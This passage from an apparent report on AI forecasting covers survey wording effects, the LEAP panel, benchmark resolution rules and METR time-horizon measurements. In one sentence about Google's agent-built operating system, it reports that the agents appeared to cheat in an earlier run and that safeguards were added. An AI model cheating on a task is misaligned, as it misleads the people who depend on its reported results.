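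Before the FAOL question, respondents dated four specific occupations, then named and dated a job likely to be among the last to be automated, so they had a specific hard case in mind. The HLMI group had only the abstract phrase "every task", which makes it easy to think of typical tasks and forget the hardest one. Changes between editions fit this account. In the fixed-probabilities format, the average date for the self-chosen last occupation moved about 32 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 (uncertainty range 5 to 59), and the date for FAOL about 38 (13 to 62), compared with 12 for HLMI. These averages leave out the most extreme answers. The FAOL date seems to follow the date for the job people had just named, although the ranges are wide. A direct test would ask a random half of the group the FAOL question without the occupation questions first.

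The survey covers machine learning research both as a task and as an occupation, which allows a closer comparison. The forecast date is 2042 for producing a machine learning paper and after 2050 for the occupation of AI researcher. One reason for the gap may be that the paper can cost any amount to produce, while the occupation requires machines to do the whole job better and more cheaply than people.

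That can't explain why respondents expect the job to be automated later than HLMI, which sets the same standard of quality and cost. They also put the surgeon's job after HLMI. Respondents gave dates for both occupations before they were asked about the last job to be automated, so the delay appears as soon as the question is about a real occupation. Of the explanations considered, the shift from an abstract total to particular jobs fits the results best. If it is right, forecasts for the remote job and the business will tend to be later than forecasts for a list of the tasks they involve, even if the list is complete.

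Surveys can also define the same term differently. In the one-year survey, where the median date for HLMI was 2030, the AI Futures Project defines HLMI as AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Leaving out physical tasks should make the date earlier, but the unrepresentative sample might too, and no one can say how much of the 17-year difference from 2047 comes from the wording.

### How the analysis changes the headline

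Summarizing what experts think requires combining answers from two questions, two formats and hundreds of curves, and the choices made in combining them can matter as much as the wording of the questions. In his reanalysis of the 2023 answers, Adamczewski pooled HLMI and FAOL into one forecast of full automation and took medians of the individual curves instead of averages. These two changes mattered more than his flexible curves.

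| Chance of full automation | HLMI, averaged | FAOL, averaged | Both pooled, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2031 | 2051 | 2048 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2110 | 2073 |
| 80% | 2110 | 2843 | 2103 |

The FAOL column comes from his rerun of the original method, which gives a 50% date of 2110, compared with the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published. The first and last columns use the same survey answers, but their 50% dates differ by 26 years.

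He argues for pooling because the original paper has two headline results and readers have to pick one. He found that the HLMI date had been reported far more widely than the FAOL date, so the public had mostly heard the earlier date. However, if respondents understood the two milestones differently, the pooled curve describes neither. He is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement.

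In the 80% row, the pooled date is slightly earlier than the date for HLMI alone, even though pooling added the FAOL answers, many of them extremely late. The switch from averages to medians causes this. Adamczewski found that for 2040 and 2060, a large majority gave FAOL very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, which raises the average but leaves the median very low. By 2500, most respondents are nearly certain of FAOL, and the remaining doubters lower the average without affecting the median. His median curves therefore start lower and end higher than the averages, so they look more confident.

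For years around 2080 and 2100, FAOL forecasts cluster near 0% and near 100%. Suppose 55 of 100 people give a 5% chance by some year and the other 45 give 95%. The average is 45.5% and the median is 5%. If ten people switch from the low group to the high one, the average rises to 54.5% and the median jumps to 95%. When a group is divided like this, the median falls within the larger cluster, while the average falls between the two, where almost nobody's answer lies. HLMI answers are skewed too, but Adamczewski didn't find two such distinct clusters.

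Averages have a weakness too, because they barely change when a small probability becomes a tiny one. Forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% average 5.05%, even though the first person's probability is ten times lower. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 3.2% and 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't use this method for the main result, because many fitted curves are so close to 0% or 100% that a single one would determine the result. When he capped the extreme forecasts to avoid this, he found that the ordinary average behaves roughly as if every probability were limited to between 10% and 90%.

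He recommends reporting two points on the curve instead of a single year, such as a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, together with the spread of opinion. For 2048, the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60%. Even these figures depend partly on the analysis, since no respondent answered a question about either year.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose "rapid", over "moderate" or "slow", as the best description of AI progress when asked at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks, so it would include many of the milestones that other surveys ask about separately. The first report misstated the result, saying that the average expert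 saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario by 2030.

titotal, who credits another forum writer, Yarrow Bouchard, with first noticing the mistake, distinguishes three questions. The report's main text treated 23% as the chance of rapid progress. A footnote described it as the chance that the panel would choose "rapid". The question itself asked for the share of panelists who would do so.

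To see how far these can diverge, take a panelist who believes that rapid progress is 23% likely and that the panel is fallible. If progress is rapid, this person gives the panel a 90% chance of choosing "rapid", and if it isn't, a 20% chance of choosing it anyway. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

For the share of votes, suppose a panel of 57 in which the person expects 49 votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid and 11 if it is not. The expected number of votes is

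0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11 ≈ 20

or 35% of the panel. The same assumptions can also be run backward, to find what someone must believe in order to answer 23%:

| Question | Answer if the person believes rapid progress is 23% likely | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? | 36% | 4% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 35% | 6% |

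Under other assumptions, a person's belief in rapid progress can be higher than the share they predict. Someone who expects 60% of the panel to recognize rapid progress if it happens, and nobody to vote for it otherwise, would have to think it 38% likely to predict a 23% share. A predicted share also mixes uncertainty about AI with expected disagreement among panelists. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of panelists to call it rapid gives the same answer as someone who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely and expects a unanimous vote.

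The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP scores this question by squared error, so the best answer is the expected share, 35% in the example. Under absolute error, it would be the more likely of the two outcomes, 11 votes (about 19%). Few panelists probably worked any of this out. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and it didn't end with a reminder of what panelists were supposed to estimate. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to misreading it.

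The institute corrected the report in three places. The passage now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but it doesn't show what respondents meant, because some probably answered one of the other two questions. titotal therefore considers the result permanently doubtful.

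Ezra Karger of the institute defended asking forecasters how the panel would vote by arguing that forecasts have to be scorable. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but they can count votes. He added that a panelist who will call any future "rapid" can still usefully forecast what the others will say. titotal accepts the need for scoring but replies that one number mixes a person's view of AI with their view of the panel. titotal proposes asking directly for the chance of each scenario, then adding one or two scorable questions about the vote.

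Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. "Slow", the lowest option, already includes AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Because panelists choose the best match, a world with much less progress would still count as "slow". The 28% predicted for "slow" is therefore not the share who expect little from AI. Setting the lowest option this high may also have raised the other answers, but nobody has tested this by giving some panelists a lower one.

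By spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute was wording a similar question more clearly. Its AGI question explicitly asked for the probability that most panelists would agree, so nobody should mistake the answer for a share of votes, although it is still a forecast of the panel's verdict.

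## What counts as completing a task without help

Panelists answering LEAP's AGI question know they are forecasting a majority verdict. They also need to know what the AI must do and how much help it may have, and question writers handle this in very different ways. Two forecasts of when AI will do a job alone can differ just because one allows a retry.

### Instructions and help along the way

Grace and colleagues end their description of the payment website with "without more input from humans". This rules out help after the AI starts but doesn't limit what a person can provide beforehand. The website's specifications can be any length, and longer ones shift work from the AI to the person writing them. If they list every page and explain how refunds work, that person has already done much of the design.

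In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with three colleagues in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, pointed out that by Google's account the prompt was "many thousands of lines" long. Google also wrote that the final run needed "no additional guidance or corrections from a human", but didn't define what would count as guidance. The set-up could restart agents that got stuck. The agents appeared to cheat in an earlier run, so the team added safeguards and ran the task again. Someone who watches a run fail, changes the set-up and starts over has arguably helped, even if the log of the final run contains no human messages.

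Independent testers face the same problem. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor and 17 coauthors (2026) had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with "a single avoidable manual intervention". In a post about the test, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues count two errors, one of which required the intervention. This run fails under the AI Impacts wording. But the word "fail" understates what the result shows about whether agents can publish apps, since the next run might need no help.

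The AI Impacts phrase is also stricter than what employers expect of people, because a human web developer would normally ask the client a few questions. Manifold users can bet on when there will be "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that an employer could use in place of a remote employee. One participant posted draft criteria, written with a language model's help, that let the AI ask clarifying questions as long as it needs no more supervision than an average person in the role.

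### Tools, attempts and success rates

AI Digest, which published the one-year survey by Binksmith and colleagues, has a general rule about which AI systems count. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a market that copies one of the survey's questions, gives the rule in full. A system must work under realistic conditions and have no "unfair advantages over human baseliners", the people whose results serve as the comparison. Agents may use tools and scaffolding (the code and prompts that let a model act as an agent), but they may not have a systematic advantage, such as internet access that the people lacked, or use computing power that costs more than paying a person to do the same work. If a model saw the test problems in training and scores substantially higher as a result, the organizers adjust or disqualify its score.

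An agent's tools may affect how many tasks it completes. On the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of 240 freelance projects, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked through a command line and 0.8% when it operated a computer with a mouse and keyboard. The difference is only two projects, so chance could explain it.

The ban on unfair advantages also determines how many attempts an agent gets. For OSWorld, the organizers reject PASS@k, in which a program grades *k* attempts and keeps the best. The students who set the human baseline apparently had one try and couldn't see the grading. For RE-Bench, Binksmith and colleagues accepted a result in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 128 half-hour attempts at each task and an automatic scorer picked the best. The human results on RE-Bench also include a best-of-eight figure, and the AI's estimated cost of $1,300 was below the human cost.

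Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of building a working payment site on each independent try. In ten tries, it has a 97% chance of building at least one that works (1 − 0.7^10). If a program can reliably identify a working site, the agent can deliver one 97% of the time, but a shop owner who has no such program and receives one of the ten at random gets a working site only 30% of the time. In the OSWorld market, a trader defended a system that explored several branches and submitted one final result, arguing that it had never seen the grading and so resembled a person considering several approaches before choosing one.

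Few questions about whole projects specify how often the AI must succeed. The AI Impacts survey sets no success rate for building the payment website, although it requires the AI to win at least half of the games in its StarCraft task and to prove theorems "routinely" in its theorem task. The draft criteria for drop-in remote workers require a 90% success rate. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time could therefore count as able to build the website but would fall far short of the remote-worker criteria.

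### Limits on cost and time

Spending limits differ by a factor of more than 30 for a project that a freelancer would do for $200, the median price in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The RLI allows each agent at most $30 per project. AI Digest's rule would allow about $200, and LEAP's definition of AGI allows five times the cost of human labor, or $1,000. The AI Impacts descriptions of single projects contain no cost limit, so a lab could spend a million dollars on one website and still show that the task was feasible.

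AI Digest's 2026 rule also covers benchmarks on which the AI solves only some of the problems. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* sets out the steps. In an invented example, people would charge $50, $100, $200, $500 and $2,000 for five projects, and an AI completes any two of them. The organizers add up the two lowest human prices, which gives $150. For each of the three projects the AI failed, they add the higher of those two prices, another $300 in total. The AI may spend $450 in all, although people would charge $2,850 for the full set. The calculation gives people and AI the same fixed budget per problem, so expensive projects that the AI never completed don't raise its allowance.

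Limits on how long the system may take to do a task are less common. The under-a-year limit in the AI Impacts definition of "feasible" covers the time a lab takes to build the system, not the time the system takes to do the job. The creator of the drop-in worker market excludes an AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person. A slower but much cheaper AI could count if employers would commonly choose it, but the creator hasn't set a threshold.

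### Judging the finished work

Some projects in the AI Impacts survey have an outside standard for success, such as a benchmark score. But for the payment website project, respondents have to decide for themselves how secure the payments must be and who would check.

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, chose human judges and a standard borrowed from the freelance market. Each project comes with the original brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered. An evaluator compares the AI's version with the professional's and picks one of three ratings:

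1. It doesn't satisfy the brief as well, or is of significantly lower quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall.

Three people rate each deliverable, and the majority decides. The automation rate, the benchmark's main score, is the percentage of projects rated 2 or 3. The researchers first tried detailed checklists for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

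No actual client judges the work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as quality that "a paying client would actually accept", but a client might accept work for $30 that they would reject for $600. The scale also combines being acceptable with matching the professional's work, so a website that is good enough to use but slightly worse than the professional's doesn't clearly fit any of the three ratings.

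Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each deliverable, while the median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An evaluator may notice a truncated video in 11 minutes but is unlikely to find a security hole in a payment system, which a reasonable client might miss too.

Evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement was easy to reach because almost every deliverable failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of deliverables would agree about 94% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same ones. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex. The top score has since risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, so evaluators now face more cases without an obvious verdict.

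### Capability, proof and public release

Under the AI Impacts definition, a milestone can be feasible before anyone has built a system that reaches it. AI Digest requires a reported score, but the system can be unreleased. In December 2024, before its o3 model was on sale, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. Binksmith and colleagues listed 24% as the best result so far, but marked it as unconfirmed because they didn't know what the run had cost. Under the 2026 rule, the organizers can also include a model that was released during the year but tested afterward, if the delay gave it no unfair advantage.

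LEAP has a stricter requirement. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AGI to be "commercially available" and to outperform a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the tasks in each non-physical occupation. Professionals' performance in 2025 is the baseline, so the standard doesn't rise as workers get better tools. A system that a lab kept for its own use would not qualify, whatever the lab published about it.

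The definition doesn't mention human help. An AI could outperform a bookkeeper on 90% of separate tasks while a person still chose the next task and passed the files along. A footnote in the institute's post gives a second, shorter definition, which refers to "top human performance" on the vast majority of tasks. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, and a panelist who had it in mind would reasonably give a later date.

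### One payment website under four definitions

Suppose a bakery owner gives a commercially available agent a written specification for an online shop. The agent stops once to ask for the bakery's bank credentials, and the owner enters them. The agent submits the finished site to an automatic checklist that it cannot see, and the site fails because refunds don't work. The agent asks to start over, the owner approves without adding anything, and the second site passes. The computing cost $25. A freelancer would have charged $800 and been allowed only one submission.

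| Definition | Bank credentials | Approved retry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Human input | Human input | This run fails, but the milestone is probably feasible |
| AI Digest's rule | Fine, because a freelancer would get them too | An unfair advantage, because a freelancer gets one graded submission | Fail |
| Remote Labor Index scale | Ignored | Ignored | Pass, if the final site is as good as a professional's |
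| LEAP's AGI definition | Not covered | Not covered | No verdict from a single job |

AI Impacts asks whether a leading lab could, within a year, build a system that needs neither interruption. That an agent came this close suggests that a lab could. If the owner had put the credentials in the specification, the agent would have needed one fewer interruption without being any more capable.

The pass on the Remote Labor Index is based only on its rating scale. In the actual benchmark, agents get everything at the start and can't contact a client. Mazeika and colleagues also left out back-end development because their web-based platform isn't suited to evaluating it, so this project would probably have been excluded.

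If the first site had passed the checklist, the run would satisfy AI Digest's rule but not the AI Impacts wording, because the owner entered the credentials. It would give LEAP panelists one more piece of evidence, about one task in one occupation.

### Precise criteria and loose ones

Question writers can prevent some of these disputes by adding detail, but a detailed test can stop measuring what people wanted to know. The creator of the drop-in worker market gives chess as an example. People once thought that an AI would need human-level intelligence to play like a grandmaster, but the machines that did it couldn't do much else. A question about AGI that used chess as its test would have resolved "yes" on a technicality.

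A Metaculus question combines several tests to avoid this. A single AI system must pass a long conversation test against expert judges, assemble a model car from the printed instructions, and reach set scores on a knowledge exam and a programming benchmark. The market's creator considers the list a good start but wants something stronger, apart from the robotics.

Even the conversation test, which the creator treats as necessary, can measure the wrong thing. To pass, the AI must convince judges that it is human. A participant objected that an honest AI would admit to being a machine and fail, however capable it was. The creator suggested having the human contestants claim to be machines too, but the participant replied that nobody would ever run such a test.

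The creator therefore relies mainly on the spirit of the question, supported by a growing list of answers to traders' questions. This makes a "yes" on a technicality less likely, but it gives a great deal of discretion to one person, who also bets in the market. The creator promises to explain the decision, listen to objections and let someone else make the final ruling if necessary, and asks people not to trade until they are satisfied with the list. The participant who raised the honesty problem joked that the real question was "In what specific year will I think we have achieved unaligned AGI?", since traders still have to predict the creator's opinion as well as the progress of AI.

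### Councils, votes and benchmarks

A resolution council spreads this discretion over several people, who agree in advance to give their best judgment when no published source can settle a question. One such question might be what share of the work people did in 2023 has since been automated by AI. No agency publishes that number, so the council would have to estimate how many fewer hours people need to produce the same things, and decide whether an ordering screen replaces a waiter. Each question could require a small research project. Someone also has to keep the council staffed and funded until the closing date, possibly decades later. If the question is about something nobody can observe, such as how risky a training run was, the members may know no more than the forecasters they are judging.

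LEAP's AGI question is decided by a vote of its existing expert panel, so it needs no new institution. A majority vote can produce an answer even though the definition is vague, but panelists may still interpret that definition differently. If 49% of the panel thinks AGI has arrived, a few people joining or leaving could change the result. The question also runs until 2100, when few of today's panelists will still be voting. Forecasters can't know how later panelists will interpret "economically useful".

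Using a benchmark as a proxy removes most of the discretion in resolving a question, but the people who run the benchmark can change it or stop publishing results. During 2025, the developers of OSWorld released a revised version, OSWorld-Verified, and their main results page no longer showed scores on the original. One trader found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from between 26% and 28% on the original to about 36% on the revision, while an OpenAI agent's score fell from 36% to about 31%. Another trader asked Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organizers, which version counted, and was told that the organizers would use their best estimate of the score on the original. By the end of the year, a trader reported that Verified scores did count, which meant that anyone who had relied on the earlier answer had forecast results on a different test. The market resolved to the 70–80% range on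 AI Digest's official figure of 72.5%.

AI Digest's 2026 rules address some of these risks. If the Remote Labor Index gets a clear successor of similar scope, the question resolves using the newest official version, and Lifland makes the final judgment in any dispute. OpenAI owns the benchmark used in Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* If the company changes the problems, the latest version counts. If nobody publishes a result in 2026, the question resolves as ambiguous, so OpenAI could affect the outcome by not publishing.

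### How often questions fail

Bosse and colleagues compared the roughly 8% annulment rate on Metaculus with the rate for questions their own AI system wrote. An expert forecaster checked 100 of the AI system's questions and found that three should be annulled, from which the researchers estimated a rate of about 4%. Their uncertainty range of 1.1% to 8.4% includes the Metaculus rate, so the lower rate for the AI system's questions could be due to chance.

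All three failures involved missing data. A US government shutdown stopped one source from collecting it, and in the other two cases the approved sources didn't publish the required information. In a separate check, outside forecasters rejected 12 of 149 machine-written questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and considered another 25 answerable but trivial or uninteresting.

Unsound questions can go unnoticed even when the annulment rate is low, because the person or program settling them may force an answer. Bosse and colleagues' automatic system annulled only one of the three questions that the expert would have annulled, and gave the other two a definite result. The researchers also write that the resolutions of professionally curated questions are frequently disputed, but they don't give a rate. Disputes may well be more common than annulments, since many, like the one over OSWorld,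 end with an ordinary resolution.

None of these figures is specific to AI milestones. The machine-written questions covered subjects such as court cases, hurricanes and interest rates, and all closed within about three months. Questions about remote jobs or AI-run businesses often stay open for years, which leaves more time for a source to disappear. If a source has a 5% chance each year of shutting down or changing its method, the chance of this happening within ten years is 40% (1 − 0.95^10). In AI Digest's survey, it happened within a few months. By May 2025, OpenAI had replaced the risk scorecard behind four of the questions, including the one that later lapsed.

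## Repeated forecasts from a standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a series of surveys that will run about once a month for three years. If a question's source disappears, the organizers can ask a better question in a later survey, which isn't possible with a one-off survey.

### What a standing panel adds

According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 of the panel's 339 experts took part in the second survey, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts' response rate of 82% isn't comparable to the 15% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, because everyone on the LEAP panel had already agreed to join. Of the 277 experts, 97 came from policy think tanks and only 57 from industry. This imbalance probably has little effect on the results, since Murphy and colleagues found small and rarely significant differences between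 the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers.

Dropouts can shift a panel's median even if nobody changes their mind. If three experts give 2030, 2040 and 2050 for a milestone and the one who said 2030 leaves, the median moves from 2040 to 2045. Researchers with a standing panel can avoid this by comparing only the people who answered both times. The Forecasting Research Institute did so for 264 experts and superforecasters who completed the first and eighth waves, and found that they had come to expect a somewhat larger impact from AI.

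The panel also builds a track record for each member. Some questions close within about a year, and the institute plans to identify the most accurate forecasters and examine their views on other topics. If members who accurately forecast 2026 benchmark results expected remote-job automation much earlier than the rest, that would be a reason to trust the earlier date, though accuracy over one year may not carry over to forecasts for 2040.

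For many questions, each panelist gives three values, which they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. This lets the researchers separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts, which the bars in the AI Impacts charts combine. Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in the experts' forecasts to individual uncertainty and 51% to disagreement.

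Panelists also explain their answers in writing. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with about 16 minutes for the AI Impacts survey, and their explanations averaged 92 words. Readers can use these explanations to check whether they are interpreting a headline number correctly. Good Judgment, the company that maintains the pool of superforecasters, did this for the fifth wave, which asked when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark. The company, which has a commercial interest in the answer, argued in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the full report differed greatly from the institute's summary.

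### METR's time horizon

LEAP's most direct questions about agents use a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. METR has skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the **time horizon** as the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the agent is expected to succeed at a stated rate.

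To find it, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% for short tasks to near 0% for long ones. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. For an invented agent with h = 8 hours and b = 1, the curve gives these success rates:

| Time a person needs | Chance that the agent succeeds |
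|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

This agent has a 50% time horizon of eight hours and an 80% time horizon of two hours. If the curve kept the same shape, its 50% horizon would have to reach 32 hours for its 80% horizon to reach eight.

The hours measure how hard a task is for people, but the agent usually works several times faster. The people METR hires know nothing about a project beforehand, so an employee who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

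An agent can have an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks while always succeeding on some and always failing on others. METR looked at GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If a shop owner's payment website were among the tasks it always failed, asking the same agent to try again wouldn't help.

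METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, because they come with complete instructions and a program can grade the result. Agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. An agent that reached eight hours on this measure would therefore still fall short of doing a day of the remote job, which includes handling half-explained requests and answering colleagues' questions.

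### The spring 2026 forecasts

In the eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, LEAP asked panelists when an AI model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Panelists also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours.

| Group | 80% horizon by end of 2026 | Year with a 50% chance of eight hours | Doubling time needed after 2026 |
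|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | About 3 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | About 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | Nearly 8 years |

The first two forecast columns show each group's median answers. The last column is derived from them, assuming that growth is steady and that the horizon reaches eight hours at the end of the year named.

The three groups nearly agreed about 2026 and then diverged. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months requires a doubling about every seven months, close to the long-run pace. The experts then seem to have expected growth to slow more than fivefold. Some of this may be because careful forecasters allow for delays that could last years when they answer questions about dates. The medians may also come from different people. But anyone who expected the trend to continue for even one more year would have named 2027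 or 2028, and half of the experts named 2030 or later.

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's median forecast for the whole year, but 18 minutes below the experts' median and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'.

The horizon has almost certainly passed those two forecasts since. At one doubling every seven months, it would have grown from 3.1 to 3.5 hours in about five weeks. In November, METR published an update with tasks that take people much longer (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review reporting, says that some capabilities were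 still growing exponentially and that the original chart had shown a doubling every four months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from the May result to eight hours by late October 2026. At one doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours around February 2027. Both dates are earlier than all three groups' medians.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites a more aggressive estimate, extrapolated from other benchmarks rather than measured by METR, that puts the best 80% time horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1. Naam's point is that it is a poor guide to ordinary work. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its internal use and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam acknowledges the objection that some tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible, which would make the real-world horizons look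 too short. Even so, a gap of that size suggests that agents could reach LEAP's eight-hour milestone years before they can reliably do a day's work inside a company.

### How precisely anyone can measure a time horizon

The gap between 3 hours 6 minutes and 3.5 hours is about 13%, and METR's own corrections have been larger. In March 2026, METR fixed a modelling mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent systems, which lowered them by up to 20% (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The forecasts resolve on whatever number METR publishes, so a change in how METR calculates it can decide which group was closest.

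The human times are another source of error. METR usually averages the times of people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put Mythos Preview's horizon anywhere from 1.3 to 7.1 hours. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that affects all models equally leaves their growth rate unchanged. Forecasts of the growth rate would therefore be safer than forecasts of a particular number of hours.

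*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without the usual assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasters who extrapolated from the fast growth while models crossed that range may have overestimated later progress. LEAP's questions start at 1.5 hours, where the usual assumption holds reasonably well.

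### What METR's own staff expected

Late in 2025, a METR employee informally polled colleagues about what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. The longest at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes. Twelve people gave an average chance of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours, and ten gave an average chance of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Interpolating between those averages gives a 50% chance of passing about 22 hours, which would require the horizon to double three times in roughly a year.

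These forecasts applied only if METR was still reporting a comparable number, and the staff put the chance of that at around 60%. METR had too few tasks longer than eight hours, and its attempts to add more might all fail. Multiplying that 60% by the 29% forecast for a horizon above 32 hours gives about a 17% chance that METR would report one.

The worry proved justified in May, when METR added Mythos Preview and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The task set had therefore stopped being reliable at the lower of the poll's two thresholds. The longer tasks in the November update may still allow an answer, but someone will have to decide whether a horizon measured on different tasks is comparable.

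Ajeya Cotra, who had joined METR by the spring, revised a forecast of the same quantity within two months. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the best model on January 14, 2026 had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is wider than Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours, so the measurement alone could hardly have shown the forecast to be wrong.

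The results on individual tasks were more persuasive. Of 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Cotra also pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a compiler from very precise instructions, work that would take one person weeks or months. Cotra's new guess for December was more than 100 hours, though it might not be possible to measure a figure that high.

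Cotra also doubts that the unit will still be meaningful at that length. Splitting an hour of debugging among several people rarely helps, because each step depends on the last, but in a month-long software project one person can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory panel. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to take on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. Cotra expects this to work only partly, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task, similar to the work of running a business.

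### A coding forecast overtaken within weeks

LEAP's fourth wave, from November 20 to December 20, 2025, asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

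The benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2's score is for the set from the third quarter of 2025. A later set could be harder, and the next model might do worse on it. The institute still expects the question to resolve at 33% or higher, because the question is about the best result achieved.

A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems. When panelists made their forecasts, each of the top four models had solved only one. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% forecast for 2026 therefore meant about two problems, and their 33% forecast for the end of 2030 meant five. With so few problems, a model whose true success rate is 15% or 60% could easily score five. The four earlier models had also solved three different problems between them, so AI as a whole improved less than the jump from one to five suggests.

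These caveats make the size of the 2026 forecast's miss less certain, but the forecast was still wrong. The median also doesn't show how much the panel disagreed. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

### Work hours, tiny companies and AGI

Other LEAP questions concern the economy more than agents working alone. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. An hour counts if a person has help from AI, so the figure could rise to 100% even if AI never completed a task alone. The median of the experts' 25th-percentile forecasts was 9%, meaning a typical expert saw a 75% chance of at least that much.

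The baseline in this question turned out to be wrong. Panelists read that the share was 2%, but a later version of the source put it at about 4.1% in November 2024. Their forecast was nine times the number they saw and a little more than four times the corrected one. Any panelists who reached their answers by multiplying the baseline would have given much higher figures if they had seen the corrected number. For example, multiplying it by nine gives 37%.

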